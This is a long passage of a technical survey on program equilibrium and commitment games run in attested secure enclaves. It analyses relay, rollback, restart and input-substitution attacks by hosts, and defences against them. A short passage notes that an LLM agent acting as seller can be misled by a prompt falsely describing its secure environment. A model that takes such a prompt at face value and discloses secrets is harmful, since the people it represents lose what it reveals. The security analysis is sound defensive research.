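Their most instructive result compares two escrow contracts, which hold a buyer's payment until the goods arrive. In the first, both sides also put down a deposit, and the contract checks a disputed item against a hash that the seller published. Suppose the item is worth 20 to the buyer, the price is 10 and the deposit is 3. The buyer gains 10 from an honest trade. But the seller can commit to sending a worthless file unless the buyer has committed to opening a dispute even if the right file arrives. A buyer who complies gets the item but loses the dispute and the deposit, for a gain of 7. The buyer complies because the alternative is no trade and no gain. The seller earns nothing extra from this, so only a slightly malicious seller would do it.

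The second contract sends contested disputes to an outside judge who is wrong less than half the time. A seller who forces a false dispute risks the judge siding with the buyer, which removes the motive, so this contract is resilient. Two mechanisms with the same purpose, both secure by the usual analysis, can therefore differ in resilience once the parties can commit.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is resilient to one commitment, because a leader who can fix only an action still defects, but not to two, which change the outcome from mutual defection to something better. Program equilibrium is meant to produce this kind of improvement, so resilience is too strict a test. The players would like a game in which commitments improve the outcome by the same amount whoever goes first. The running example has this property as long as the programs output definite actions.

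This suggests a simple remedy for the Prisoner's Dilemma that does not change the order of the handshake. If both players use the same measured outer program, it can refuse to supply random numbers to the inner programs that choose the moves. The leader then can do no better than offer the clique program. However, the players would be unable to use programs that simulate their counterparts, because those programs need random numbers in order to halt. The remedy does not help in the division game, where the leader can take nearly everything by making a definite demand.

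### One player, several enclaves

So far Alice's program has been a commitment because she could not replace it. A quote shows that some enclave runs a certain program, but not that Alice can't replace it. Other enclaves may also act for her, and this one may no longer act for her in an hour. In the model of Pass and colleagues, the owner of a processor can install as many enclaves as she likes.

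Suppose Alice launches the clique program, lets it exchange quotes with Bob's, and waits for its signed output, "cooperate". If the actual move in the base game is a payment from her bank account, she can still withhold it. The enclave ran faithfully and its quote was genuine, but it had no control over the account. Without exclusivity, Alice can deviate undetectably even if the measurement is perfect, so by the theorem of Duclaux and colleagues mutual defection is the only pure equilibrium outcome, as it would be with no measurement.

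The greedy leader also loses her power, because her threat to defect against everyone who turns her down works only if she can't withdraw it. If she can launch a milder program a minute after Bob refuses, she will. Bob expects this, so he refuses.

Alice may not even own the enclave that produced the quote. *PRA-TLS* (2026) describes a relay attack in which a dishonest program forwards an attestation request to another machine that runs the expected software, then presents that machine's genuine answer as its own.

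The quote also goes out of date. Sardar and colleagues treat the evidence as valid only at the time the machine generates and presents it, and they suggest repeating the attestation on long connections. Repetition shortens the time between checks, but Alice can still switch programs between two checks or after the last one.

### Sealing the programs before showing them

Cryptography has a standard way to make two people choose simultaneously over a network. Each sends a commitment, which fixes their choice without revealing it, and neither reveals their choice until both commitments have arrived. Let $m_A$ be the measurement of Alice's program and $r_A$ a long random number.

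1. Alice sends Bob the hash $c_A = H(\text{Alice}, m_A, r_A)$, and Bob sends Alice $c_B = H(\text{Bob}, m_B, r_B)$.
2. Once both hashes have arrived, the players send each other the measurements, the random numbers and the quotes.
3. Each side recomputes the other's hash, and checks that the measurement in the quote is the one that was sealed.

Bob learns nothing useful from $c_A$ because the hash includes a random number. Without it, he could hash every well-known program and look for a match. He can't change his program after step 2, because he would need to find a second program and random number with the same hash. If the hash left out the names, Bob could copy Alice's submission without choosing a program himself, by sending her own $c_A$ back to her, waiting for her to open it, and opening his copy in the same way.

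Sealing the programs restores Tennenholtz's game, with its full range of equilibria, if both players open their envelopes. But either player may see the other's program and then decline to continue. Whether that benefits the player who declines depends on what happens in the base game when nobody moves.

The players also lose the one benefit of moving in order, which was that a follower could read the leader's clique program and copy it. With sealed programs, they have to agree on the exact text beforehand or use programs that tolerate differences. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) studies a simpler case without a leader, in which the players commit to rules for reacting to each other's actions and an outcome counts if it is consistent with all the rules. If both players commit to "do what the other does", mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with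 the rules, so something else has to select cooperation.

A deeper problem is that sealing protects a player who doesn't want to go first, but Alice does. She can send Bob $m_A$ and $r_A$ along with the envelope. Once he checks that they match it, he is a follower who knows that he faces the greedy program, and he would be better off if he could not read the message.

The players can make this harder by having the enclave draw the random number and keep it from its own host until the other envelope has arrived. Alice can then show Bob a quote from a greedy enclave, but she can't prove that it is the one she sealed, because she could have another one running. This lack of exclusivity protects Bob, so a repair that gives Alice exactly one enclave, known to everyone, makes her a credible leader again.

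### Tying the enclave to a connection and to assets

The well-understood remedy for relay attacks is to include something in the quote that belongs to only one connection. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), constructions that include just a random challenge are weak, because an attacker can reuse the challenge in a second connection and read both connections. Including the server's certificate is stronger, because an attacker then needs a private key from inside the protected environment.

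In the draft by Sheffer and colleagues, both sides compute a value from the first two handshake messages and the public key that identifies the attesting side. The messages contain fresh random numbers from each side. The enclave puts the computed value into its quote. If Alice's host forwards Bob's request to an honest machine elsewhere, that machine's key is different and the values don't match. The enclave must also check that it holds the corresponding private key. Otherwise a host could run the handshake itself and use the enclave only to sign whatever value it needed.

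*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) ties the quote to the one-time key that the server generates for each connection, without changing the TLS software. Sardar and colleagues derive a similar value after the handshake. They say the platform must also guarantee that the identity key originates in the enclave and never leaves it, that the measurement covers the TLS code, and that only signed code can request evidence. The IETF, the internet's standards body, has set up a working group to turn such proposals into a standard that includes mutual attestation. In November 2026 the proposals were still drafts, and Sheffer and colleagues say theirs needs a formal proof of security.

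Channel binding assures Bob that his messages reach the enclave that produced the quote, and an ordinary certificate can identify that enclave as Alice's. Neither prevents Alice from also acting through another enclave or by hand.

That requires the enclave to have sole control over whatever the move consists of. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* describes an AI agent with its own account on the social network X and an Ethereum cryptocurrency wallet. To prove that no human was behind the posts, the developers put the account's credentials and the wallet's key in an enclave, with no copies elsewhere.

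The same idea works for a program game in which cooperating means making a payment.

1. Alice's enclave generates a key pair. The private key stays inside, and the measured code contains no instruction to export it.
2. The enclave puts the public key into its quote, next to the measurement.
3. Alice transfers the money at stake to the address that belongs to this key.
4. Bob checks the quote and the balance. From then on, only the program he has checked can spend the money.

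The enclave has to create the key itself, because Alice could keep a copy of any key she supplied. Once that key controls the money, launching other enclaves doesn't give her another way to make a move. The age of the quote also doesn't matter, because a payment signed with this key next week still comes from the same program, as long as the program cannot update itself and the isolation holds.

Alice can combine asset binding with sealing. She funds an address before she reveals which program controls it, and her enclave discloses the connection once both envelopes are open, because disclosing it earlier would make her the first mover.

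The method works only for actions that require a key. It suits cryptocurrency and, to some extent, online accounts, although the company that runs a website can usually reset a password. If cooperating means not attacking someone, or not building a competing product, Alice has no key to hand over that would stop her from doing either.

### One enclave for both programs

The players can also rebuild Tennenholtz's computer on one machine instead of using two. One enclave runs a short public program, the launcher, whose measurement both players check before they send anything. Each player uploads a program over an encrypted channel. When the launcher has both, it accepts no more changes, gives each program the full text of the other, runs them, and releases the two moves together.

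This solves several problems. Neither player sees the other's program before submitting their own. The programs receive complete source code, so they can compare texts, search for proofs or run simulations without rebuilding anything from a hash. Each program acts in a game with only one copy of each player. The launcher can also hold both players' keys and carry out the moves itself.

*zk-Agreements* (2025) proposes something close to this for private contracts. The parties keep the terms of their agreement secret, one protected environment evaluates them, and only the results become public. The design assumes that nobody physically tampers with the hardware and that little information leaks through side channels such as timing.

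Alice could still lead here by showing Bob the encrypted file she uploaded and the key that opens it, which proves what she submitted. But if the launcher lets players replace their programs until the game starts, Bob learns little from this, because she may have replaced the file since. She would then have to give sole control of her login to another enclave that uploads only the greedy program, which is possible but much more work than sending her quote first.

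The main drawback of a shared enclave is that both players depend on one machine and whoever runs it. Sun and colleagues warn that a central mediator handling everyone's commitments can use what it learns about the participants' strategies, take bribes to misreport them, or collude with one side. An enclave removes most of these opportunities while its isolation holds, since its host can't read the programs. If the isolation fails, the damage is greater than with two machines, where Alice could break into her own enclave and fake her own side of the game. If she hosts the shared enclave and breaks into it, she can read Bob's program, choose his move as well as hers, and spend any money whose key he left there. The players can have a third party host the enclave, but that party can stop the game at any point, and Bob has to consider whether Alice is paying it.

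## Inputs, restarts and outputs under the host's control

On Tennenholtz's shared computer, the players can't intervene after submitting their programs. With an enclave, the host passes in every input, can run the program again, and decides what to do with the signed output. This control would be a problem even if the isolation were perfect and the measurement covered every line of code.

### Delivering the counterpart's quote

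Alice's host passes Bob's quote to her enclave. The signature and the challenge stop her from forging a quote or reusing an old one, but she can pass in a genuine quote from the wrong enclave. She could do this, for example, if the clique program checks one quote and then signs a move.

1. Alice launches the clique program and, next to it, a second enclave that runs "always defect".
2. She passes Bob's challenge to her clique program and sends him the resulting quote. His enclave finds a match and cooperates.
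3. She passes her clique program's challenge to the second enclave and brings back that enclave's quote. Her clique program finds a mismatch and defects.

Alice gets 5 and Bob gets 0, although every signature is genuine and both clique programs ran as written. Bob's enclave receives the same quote whichever move Alice wants, so she can deviate without being detected, and cooperation is no longer an equilibrium.

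An encrypted channel prevents this if the enclaves set it up before they identify themselves. Each enclave creates a key pair, sends the other its public key, and puts both public keys into its quote. From then on it accepts only messages encrypted under a secret derived from its own private key and the other's public key. If Alice gives her enclave the wrong public key, that key appears in its quote, and Bob's enclave defects. If she gives it the right one, her second enclave can't stand in for Bob's, because it lacks the private key of Bob's enclave.

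The program also has to discard messages it can't decrypt. The clique program as written defects whenever it has no valid, matching quote, so Alice could make it defect by handing it garbage data. It should defect only when Bob's enclave itself has sent proof that it is running a different program.

The two-party protocol of Pass and colleagues takes similar precautions. It stops if decryption fails, accepts each kind of call only once, and rejects any encrypted message it has already seen. Without this last check, Alice could feed her enclave's own message back to it, and the enclave would accept it as Bob's, because both sides encrypt under the same key. With these checks, Alice can deliver Bob's messages or withhold them, but she can't replace them.

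### Facts about the world

This protection works because the program can check the signature of the processor that produced the quote, but most facts have no such signature. Suppose Alice's program should cooperate only if her bank account holds at least 100. If the program asks the host for the balance, Alice can enter any number. The enclave could instead open its own encrypted connection to the bank, with the host only relaying the traffic. The balance would then be as reliable as the bank, but Bob would have to trust the bank too.

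A public ledger, such as a blockchain, can supply some facts without a bank. *Giving State to the Stateless*, by Kaptchuk, Green and Miers, studies enclaves that read such a ledger and check its proof that an entry was published. A program can then make its move depend on a payment. But the host still delivers the ledger, and it can deliver an old copy, with its valid proof, from before Alice spent the money. The enclave can rule this out by drawing a random number and requiring the host to publish it on the ledger, because any copy that contains the number must date from after the draw.

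No bank or ledger records what an item is worth to Bob. Suppose Alice sells something that costs her nothing, and Bob values it at either 4 or 10. Their programs agree to trade at half of Bob's valuation, so he should pay 2 or 5. If he values it at 10 but enters 4, he pays 2 and gains 8, instead of the 5 he would gain by telling the truth. Alice can verify every line of the program that received the number, but she can't learn from that whether the number is true.

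### Program games with private information

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, extended program equilibrium to players with private information, which earlier work had left out. A player's type is what that player knows and the others don't, such as a valuation or the strength of an army. The players know how likely each combination of types is. Each player submits a device that reads the other devices, then determines the player's action and which other players learn the player's type.

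In this equilibrium, a device reveals its owner's type only to players who submitted the agreed devices. If every player did so, the devices use the revealed types to play the agreed actions. If one player submits something else, the others share their types only with each other and punish the deviator together. The devices avoid circular reasoning because they test which device the other player submitted instead of waiting to see what it decides. Attested programs can run the same test on measurements.

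The result is a folk theorem. Let $x_j(t_j)$ be the payoff that player $j$ expects with type $t_j$, and let $\tau_{-j}$ be a joint punishment that the other players base on their own types $t_{-j}$. The equilibrium payoffs are exactly the feasible ones for which some punishment satisfies

$$x_j(t_j) \ \geq\ \max_{a_j}\ \mathbb{E}\big[u_j(t, (a_j, \tau_{-j}(t_{-j}))) \,\big|\, t_j\big]$$

for every player $j$ and every type $t_j$. This is the minimax condition again, for a player who doesn't know the others' types. The set includes every efficient outcome, meaning every outcome that nobody can improve on for one player without hurting another.

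Their example shows why disclosure should be conditional. Two countries dispute a territory, and the first doesn't know how strong the second's army is. Inspectors could settle the question and avert a war, but they would also discover a weak point that the first country could attack. The second country therefore refuses the inspection and, if its army is strong, may have to fight. Conditional disclosure lets it admit the inspectors on the condition that the first country's device is committed not to attack the weak point.

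All of this assumes that disclosure is verifiable. A player may stay silent but can't reveal a false type. Françoise Forges had proved a folk theorem in 2013 for players who can't disclose anything verifiably, and it has an additional condition, called incentive compatibility. No player may gain by having the others act on a false type $s_j$:

$$x_j(t_j) \ \geq\ \mathbb{E}\big[u_j(t, \mu(s_j, t_{-j})) \,\big|\, t_j\big],$$

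where $\mu$ is the agreed plan of action. The sale at half of Bob's valuation violates this condition, because 5 is less than 8. A fixed price of 3 satisfies it, since the number Bob enters no longer affects what he pays. But if buyer and seller both have private valuations, a theorem by Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) shows that in general no incentive-compatible arrangement brings about every worthwhile trade unless an outsider subsidises it.

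Attestation verifies the device, but the host still supplies the type, so for valuations and other preferences the players can again reach only Forges's smaller set of payoffs. DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that a player who shares source code may also reveal private information, and they suggest separating the strategy's code from the private part. Enclaves do this well, since Bob can load his data over an encrypted channel after Alice has checked the code. But the measurement doesn't cover the data, so Bob can load whatever he wants, and better hardware would not remove this tension between privacy and verification.

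The exception is private information that consists of a file. A design, a dataset or a piece of software can go into the enclave, where the other player's program can examine it directly. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe something similar, a secure box in which copies of the players' AI agents read each other in full and report only what their devices permit. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents.

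They also built a version that, like Oesterheld's program, simulates the other programs, so the players don't need identical code. It stops at random with a small probability $\varepsilon$, and a deviator can gain at most $\bar{u}\,((1-\varepsilon)^{-2} - 1)$, where $\bar{u}$ is the highest payoff in the game. For $\bar{u} = 5$, this bound is about 0.10 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and 1.17 when it is 0.1. The construction requires a random signal that no player can influence, but an enclave's host may be able to influence it by restarting the program.

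### Running the program again

In the model of Pass and colleagues, an enclave keeps its memory between calls, so a program can record that it has made its move and refuse to make another. A real enclave loses its memory when the power goes off, so a program that needs to survive a power loss has to save its state on a disk that the host controls. Even if the enclave seals the saved state, the host can keep an old copy and restore it later.

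*Rollbaccine* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) defines a rollback attack as making the disk reflect only some initial part of what the program wrote to it. Its example is a program that allows ten guesses at a password and keeps the count on disk. The host lets someone guess, crashes the machine, restores the file from before the guess, and restarts the program. Repeating this allows unlimited guesses. While the program is running, it can detect such tampering by comparing the disk with a record in memory. A crash erases that record, so the program can't distinguish an attack from an ordinary power failure.

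Rollback breaks state continuity. As *Chimera* (2026) uses the term, an application has state continuity if, after an interruption, it always resumes in the state it was in before. *Chimera* notes that current enclave platforms still don't guarantee this.

The host doesn't need an old copy of the state if it can install the program again from scratch. *The Forking Way* (2024), which studies such attacks on blockchains, gives the example of a contract that draws a winning lottery ticket inside an enclave. The host runs the enclave several times, or several copies at once, and publishes the ticket it likes best.

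The ideal model leaves out rollback, so a protocol proved secure in that model can be insecure on real hardware. In *AGATE*, Martinico and Kohlweiss cite a protocol that is secure in the model of Pass and colleagues but leaks secrets if the host can roll back an enclave. Their own model requires the designer to list the attacks the host can carry out and the features the enclave can rely on. They then sketch how a program with access to trusted storage can regain protection against rollback.

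### Choosing among random draws

Return to the lopsided bargain in which Alice always cooperates and Bob cooperates half the time. Bob's enclave draws a random number and signs the resulting move. If the move is "cooperate", Bob can discard it and run the program again. A program that cooperates with probability $q$ produces at least one defection in $n$ runs with probability

$$1 - q^n.$$

For $q = 1/2$ and five runs this is 31/32, or about 97%. The payoffs change as follows if Bob stops at the first defection.

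| Runs Bob allows himself | Chance of a defection to use | Alice's average | Bob's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.50 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 75% | 0.75 | 4.50 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 0.38 | 4.75 |
| 5 | 96.9% | 0.09 | 4.94 |

A single rerun pushes Alice's payoff below the 1 that she can get by defecting. If she expects a rerun, she refuses the bargain, and both players get 1. The greedy leader who cooperates 34% of the time has the same problem. One rerun lowers the follower's average payoff from accepting from 1.02 to about 0.35, so the leader can't make the offer without ruling out reruns.

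Deterministic programs are safe from this because the same inputs always give the same output. Oesterheld's simulating program draws random numbers, but it is also safe against a copy of itself, because the two copies cooperate whatever the numbers are.

Some equilibria in which the players move at random survive restarts. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. In equilibrium, both randomise evenly. Heads and tails are then equally good against an unknown coin, so neither player gains by restarting to get a different draw. But if Alice's host can read Bob's signed move first, she can rerun her program until its move wins. Ordinary mixed equilibria are therefore safe from restarts only while the moves stay hidden. The lopsided bargain fails whether or not they are hidden, because Bob prefers defection whatever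 Alice does.

Punishments can fail too. In some games, holding a deviator to the minimax payoff requires a randomised punishment, which may include actions the punisher dislikes. Tennenholtz's program uses such punishments. A host who can choose among the draws will pick the action that suits the punisher best, and the deviator can predict that action and respond to it. In the running example, the punishment is to defect for certain, so the threat still works.

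### Counters, keys and ledgers

One defence is to keep everything in memory. The enclave creates a key pair when it starts, never saves the private key, and uses it to sign its move. *The Forking Way* points out that a host then can't obtain several outputs that all verify under the same public key, provided everyone has agreed which instance counts. Bob must accept the key before the program makes its draw, because otherwise Alice could run a hundred instances and offer him the key of the one she prefers. But an ordinary crash destroys the key, and access to any money it controls is lost.

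A program that has to survive crashes can use a monotonic counter, which is a number in protected hardware that can only go up. In the usual method, which *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) describes, the enclave raises the counter before saving its state and includes the new value in the encrypted file as a version number. When it restarts, it compares the file's number with the counter and can recognize an old file because its number is too low. The program should raise the counter before it draws, because otherwise a host could get a second draw by crashing the machine between the draw and the update. *The Forking Way* discusses a scheme that uses this order.

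According to *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026), commercial platforms rarely offer such counters. Each counter also belongs to one machine, so if the program moves to another machine, the counter's value has to move with it. A fresh copy of the program on a second processor has its own counter. Counters therefore need to be used together with an agreed key.

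Another option is to store copies elsewhere. Chu and colleagues' system copies everything an enclave writes to disk onto backup machines and restores the latest version after a rollback. It slowed most of their test programs by at most 19%, but one that imitates a mail server and constantly waits for its writes to finish lost 71% of its throughput. In a game, at least one backup would have to be outside Alice's control. Chu and colleagues distinguish systems that restore the data from those that only detect a rollback and then stop. Detection is enough to prevent Alice from choosing among draws, although she can still stop the game.

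Kaptchuk and colleagues take a different approach. They let the host rerun the program but make sure that it gains nothing by doing so. They reach their design by way of some that fail. Encrypting the saved state doesn't help, because the host replays an old file. Storing the state on a public ledger doesn't help either, because the host replays an old copy of the ledger. What does work is to put the inputs on the ledger:

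1. Before each step, the host publishes a sealed commitment to the program's next input, under an identifier that belongs to this enclave.
2. The host gives the enclave the input, the saved state and the ledger's proof of publication.
3. The enclave checks that the newest commitment matches the input, and that the number of commitments equals the step number in its saved state.
4. It computes its random numbers from the inputs with a secret key, instead of drawing new ones.

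The host can still replay an old state with an old ledger. But the old ledger fixes the old input, which fixes the random numbers, so the program repeats its earlier output. Step 4 would not be enough without the ledger, because in a program with several steps the host could go back and try a different input. The method requires the enclave to store only one secret key.

### Drawing the random number jointly

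Two players can get the same protection from each other without a ledger. Like Tennenholtz's programs, an attested program can output a probability instead of tossing a coin itself. It signs "cooperate with probability one half" and leaves the draw to a procedure that neither host controls. Running the program again then produces the same statement. (A computer with $k$ binary digits can represent the probability only to within $2^{-k}$, as Tennenholtz notes, but this is close enough for any practical game.)

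The draw can come from the challenges that the two enclaves exchange anyway.

1. Alice's enclave draws a number $n_A$ and sends Bob's its hash.
2. Bob's enclave replies with its own number $n_B$.
3. Alice's enclave reveals $n_A$, and Bob's checks it against the hash.
4. Both compute $r_A = H(n_A, n_B, \text{Alice})$ and $r_B = H(n_A, n_B, \text{Bob})$, and use them as the random numbers for the two players' moves.

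Alice had to fix $n_A$ before she could know $n_B$, and Bob had to choose $n_B$ knowing only a hash of $n_A$. If Alice restarts her enclave, it draws a new $n_A$ that doesn't match the hash she already sent, and Bob's enclave won't begin a second game. The restart fails because Bob's machine holds a record that she can't roll back. The enclaves should exchange these numbers over their encrypted channel, since a host who sees an unwelcome draw might end the game before the moves take effect.

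Several existing systems use parts of this procedure. *Verifiable Randomness for Blockchain-Based Lottery Systems* (2026) describes lotteries in which each participant publishes the hash of a private value and reveals the value after all the hashes have been published. In *Not eXactly Byzantine* (2025), each enclave contributes a random share to the seed of a common generator. The lottery paper also mentions verifiable random functions, whose output only the holder of a secret key can compute but anyone can check. If Alice's key is fixed before Bob sends his challenge, such a function gives her exactly one valid draw for that challenge, however often she restarts.

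The players can do slightly better with a trusted clock. Pass and colleagues show that two parties can flip a coin fairly if one of them has an attested processor with such a clock, which is impossible without special hardware.

### When a signed output binds anyone

Tennenholtz's computer doesn't have to carry out the moves the programs choose, and an enclave usually can't. When it can't, a signed "cooperate" from Alice's enclave is only a statement about what a program computed.

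The enclave's output binds the host if the output is itself the move, such as a payment signed with a key that only the enclave holds. Releasing a secret can also be such a move if the secret exists only inside the enclave. Kaptchuk and colleagues describe ransomware that keeps the decryption key for a victim's files in an enclave and releases it when a payment appears on the ledger. The criminals would not need to be online, and the victim could verify beforehand that paying will release the key.

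For moves outside the machine, such as staying out of a rival's market, the players can put up deposits. Suppose Alice's enclave has signed "cooperate" and a contract on a blockchain holds a deposit $d$ that she loses if she defects. If Bob cooperates, defecting gets her $5 - d$ instead of 3. If Bob defects, it gets her $1 - d$ instead of 0. She does better by cooperating in both cases if $d$ is more than 2. But the contract can't check for itself whether she cooperated, just as an enclave can't check such facts about the outside world. A judge or an inspector has to report it, and the players have to trust that person.

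Even when an output is binding, the host still has to deliver it. Kaptchuk and colleagues can prevent a program from continuing until the host has published the program's previous output, but they note that the enclave can't force the host to publish anything.

### Selling an invention through an enclave

In *NDAI* (2025), Stephenson, Miller and colleagues work through a case in which both disclosure and payment can be binding outputs. An inventor who wants to sell an idea has to explain it, and a buyer who has heard the explanation no longer needs to pay. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Richard Nelson described this problem around 1960. Legal agreements such as the non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which the paper's title plays on, help only partly, since the inventor must detect a violation and prove it in court.

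In the model, an invention is worth $\omega$, a number between 0 and 1 that only the seller knows. Without the buyer, the seller can get $\alpha_0\omega$ from it, where $\alpha_0$ is a fraction that both sides know. The seller can disclose any part $\hat\omega$ of the value. The buyer then gains $\hat\omega - P$ by paying a price $P$, or $\hat\omega$ by taking the idea without paying. Taking it is always better for the buyer, so the seller discloses nothing and gets $\alpha_0\omega$, and the buyer gets 0.

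With an enclave, the sale goes like this:

1. Both sides agree to delegate to programs in the enclave. If either refuses, the outcome is the one without a sale.
2. The buyer gives its agent a budget, and the seller gives its agent the invention.
3. Inside the enclave, the seller's agent shows the invention to the buyer's agent, and they bargain.
4. If both accept, the enclave releases the invention to the buyer and the payment to the seller. If either declines, it deletes everything.

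The agents split the gain from trade equally, so the seller receives a share $\theta = (1 + \alpha_0)/2$ of the invention's value $\omega$. Suppose $\omega$ is 0.5 and $\alpha_0$ is 0.2. Without the enclave, the seller gets 0.1 and the buyer gets nothing. With it, the price is 0.3 and the buyer keeps 0.2. Stephenson and colleagues prove that if the enclave is secure and the agents make no mistakes, full disclosure at the price $\theta\omega$ is the only equilibrium outcome, and both agents prefer this outcome to having no enclave.

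The result depends on what the seller puts in. The buyer's agent can examine the invention itself, so the seller can withhold something but can't disclose anything that isn't there. This is close to the verifiable disclosure that DiGiovanni and Clifton assume. Stephenson and colleagues prefer direct examination to cryptographic proofs of selected facts, because a buyer may not know which facts to ask about. In their example, a buyer with proof that something lifts 10,000 pounds on little gasoline mistakes an elephant for a forklift.

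The model treats the seller's outside option $\alpha_0$ as common knowledge, but in practice the seller would have to state it, and nothing in the enclave could confirm it. Although the enclave prevents theft of the idea, a seller whose true figure is 0.2 could still claim 0.6, which would raise the share $\theta$ from 0.6 to 0.8 and the price in the example from 0.3 to 0.4.

Stephenson and colleagues also consider agents that make mistakes. The buyer's agent aims to pay $\theta\omega$ but misses by a random amount. The seller's agent rejects anything too low, and a budget limits how much the buyer can overpay. With a seller's share of 0.6, the buyer still profits on average despite errors of up to 0.6 in either direction, compared with 0.4 without the limit. They conclude that these safeguards preserve most of the gains from trade.

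That conclusion is too generous. Half of all errors are underpayments, and the seller's agent rejects every one, so even tiny errors cancel half the sales. For the largest errors the paper considers, up to $2\theta$ either way, the buyer's average gain is $(6 - 11\theta)/24$. This is positive only if $\theta$ is below 6/11, which by the model's bargaining formula means that $\alpha_0$ is below 1/11. The buyer's agent can easily offset small errors by aiming slightly above the agreed price. The paper considers such a supplement, but finds that for the largest errors a small one helps only if the seller's share is below one half.

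The enclave itself is also not perfectly secure, so Stephenson and colleagues divide the secret among several providers in their model and calculate when collusion would be profitable. They estimate that five providers, any three of whom can reconstruct the secret, can protect an invention worth about \$1 billion. The estimate depends on assumptions they call somewhat ad hoc, including that a provider caught cheating would lose \$7.5 billion and that larger conspiracies are disproportionately easy to detect. Without the assumption about detection, the same calculation gives about \$340 million.

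Restarts cause a problem that the model leaves out. Stephenson and colleagues note that a buyer might set a low budget on purpose, as a commitment to pay little. This is normally risky because a seller with a good alternative will decline. A buyer who can rerun the session avoids the risk by starting with a tiny budget and raising it until the seller's agent accepts. An agent that insists on $\theta\omega$ is immune only if it never makes a mistake. If a language model wrongly accepts a bad offer in 5% of sessions, a buyer with 20 tries succeeds 64% of the time. The acceptance rule therefore belongs in ordinary code. The seller should also encrypt the invention under a key that exists only in the enclave's memory, so that a restarted enclave can't read the invention and the promised deletion is real.

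Language models also have to rely on what they are told about where they are running. A follow-up, *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026), gives a model the seller's role and a prompt that explains the protected environment, and asks it to decide what technical information to disclose. Anyone could give the same prompt to a model on an ordinary computer and read everything it reveals. So before the model receives the invention, a program that checks the quote has to decide what to disclose.

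The payment and the invention have to change hands together, which is easier if the buyer hosts the enclave. The program can wait until the payment appears on a ledger and then release the invention. By then the seller has the money, so the buyer has a strong incentive to let the program finish.

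## Aborted runs

A program can fail to produce a move because it never finishes, and game theorists have rules for that case. But when the players use separate machines, a host can also stop a program that would have finished. The players' payoffs then depend on the base game.

### Programs that never finish

Tennenholtz excludes programs that run forever by using a loop-free language and penalizing faulty programs. The drawback is that no player can write a program that simulates the other player's program.

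Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, allows any program at all and charges for running time instead. If player $i$'s program outputs the action $a_i$ after $t_i$ steps, and the other program also outputs an action, the player gets

$$\delta^{t_i}\, u_i(a_1, a_2),$$

where $\delta$ is slightly below 1 and the base game has no negative payoffs. The idea comes from economics, where people value a dollar next year less than a dollar today. A player whose program never outputs an action gets 0. If only one program outputs an action, its owner gets the highest payoff that action could have earned, again discounted for time. Fortnow chose this generous rule so that one player doesn't suffer for the other's endless computation.

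Fortnow suggests a $\delta$ of about $1 - 10^{-12}$. A program that takes a billion steps to reach mutual cooperation then earns 2.997 instead of 3. After about 1.1 trillion steps the payoff falls below 1, and the player would have done better to defect at once. Checking every 40-bit string takes about that many steps, even at one step per string, so searching for proofs quickly takes too long, while comparing two texts barely reduces the payoff.

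Fortnow's equilibrium program compares texts, as Tennenholtz's does, but punishes a mismatch differently. It runs the counterpart's program until it outputs an action, then picks the reply that hurts the deviator most. If the run never ends, both players get 0, so the deviator gains nothing.

A program that knows the deviator's action can punish more harshly. In matching pennies, where the winner gets 1 and the loser 0, Tennenholtz's program can only toss a fair coin, which holds a deviator to an average of one half. Fortnow's program finds out which side the deviator is showing and holds them to 0. The deviator can't avoid this by randomizing, because programs in Fortnow's model are deterministic. Fortnow calls the payoff a deviator is held to the pure minimax, but it is usually called the pure maximin. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both programs hold a deviator to 1.

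Players can still randomise by choosing between programs. In Fortnow's folk theorem, each program contains a random string, and the XOR of the two strings selects a pair of actions. This lets the players coordinate their random choices, provided neither sees the other's string before choosing their own.

Reducing payoffs as programs take longer to run also removes some equilibria. In one of Fortnow's games, a particular action guarantees a player 1, the most that player can ever get. Any program that takes time to read its counterpart leaves this player with slightly less than 1, so the player takes the action immediately and the agreement fails. For the same reason, terms in the running example that leave a player with exactly 1 are no longer an equilibrium.

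The model also produces equilibria in games that otherwise have none. Suppose two players each name a whole number, the higher number wins 100, and a tie splits the money. Any number loses to a larger one, so the game has no Nash equilibrium. Fortnow's programs both name 1 if their texts match. If the texts differ, Fortnow's program runs the other player's program and names a number one higher. A player who deviates therefore gets nothing, while two players who both use Fortnow's program split the prize.

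A shared machine must award all of these payoffs, and the punishment also requires a simulated run to end whenever the real run does. Attestation can violate the second requirement, because Alice can change the program that detects simulations so that it loops forever in a simulation and defects in the real run. Bob's program then never finishes, and Fortnow's rule gives Alice a payoff of 5.

A step limit keeps Bob's program from simulating Alice's forever. It can run the simulation for at most a million steps, say, and defect if no action has appeared by then. In *FastKitten* (Das, Eckey and colleagues, 2019), a system that runs contracts inside an enclave, all participants agree beforehand on the most steps a contract may take in each round. But a step limit can't make a program output anything after its host has switched off the machine.

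### Stopping before anything takes effect

Alice's exit payoff, $x$, is what she gets if her host stops her enclave before either player's move has taken effect. If cooperating means making a payment and defecting means not making one, Bob's program gets no response from her enclave and doesn't pay either, so $x$ is 1. If Alice could trade with someone else instead, $x$ might be 2.

No punishment can push Alice below $x$, because she can always stop. Her minimax payoff was the lowest value to which the others could hold her best reply. With stopping as an additional reply, it becomes

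$$\min_{s_{-i}} \max\Big\{x_i,\ \max_{s_i} u_i(s_i, s_{-i})\Big\} = \max\{x_i, v_i\}.$$

The two sides are equal because $x_i$ doesn't depend on what the other players do.

The folk theorem's payoffs remain equilibrium payoffs only if they give each player at least the larger of $x_i$ and $v_i$. A player whose agreed payoff is below $x_i$ would stop. If each player's agreed payoff meets this condition, Tennenholtz's program still gives an equilibrium, because a player gets at most $v_i$ by submitting a different program and $x_i$ by stopping, and neither is more than the agreed payoff.

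In the running example, a higher exit payoff makes the most one-sided bargain less one-sided. The favored player cooperates with probability $q$, the other player always cooperates, and their averages are $5 - 2q$ and $3q$. Setting $3q$ equal to the floor gives these limits, if both players have the same exit payoff:

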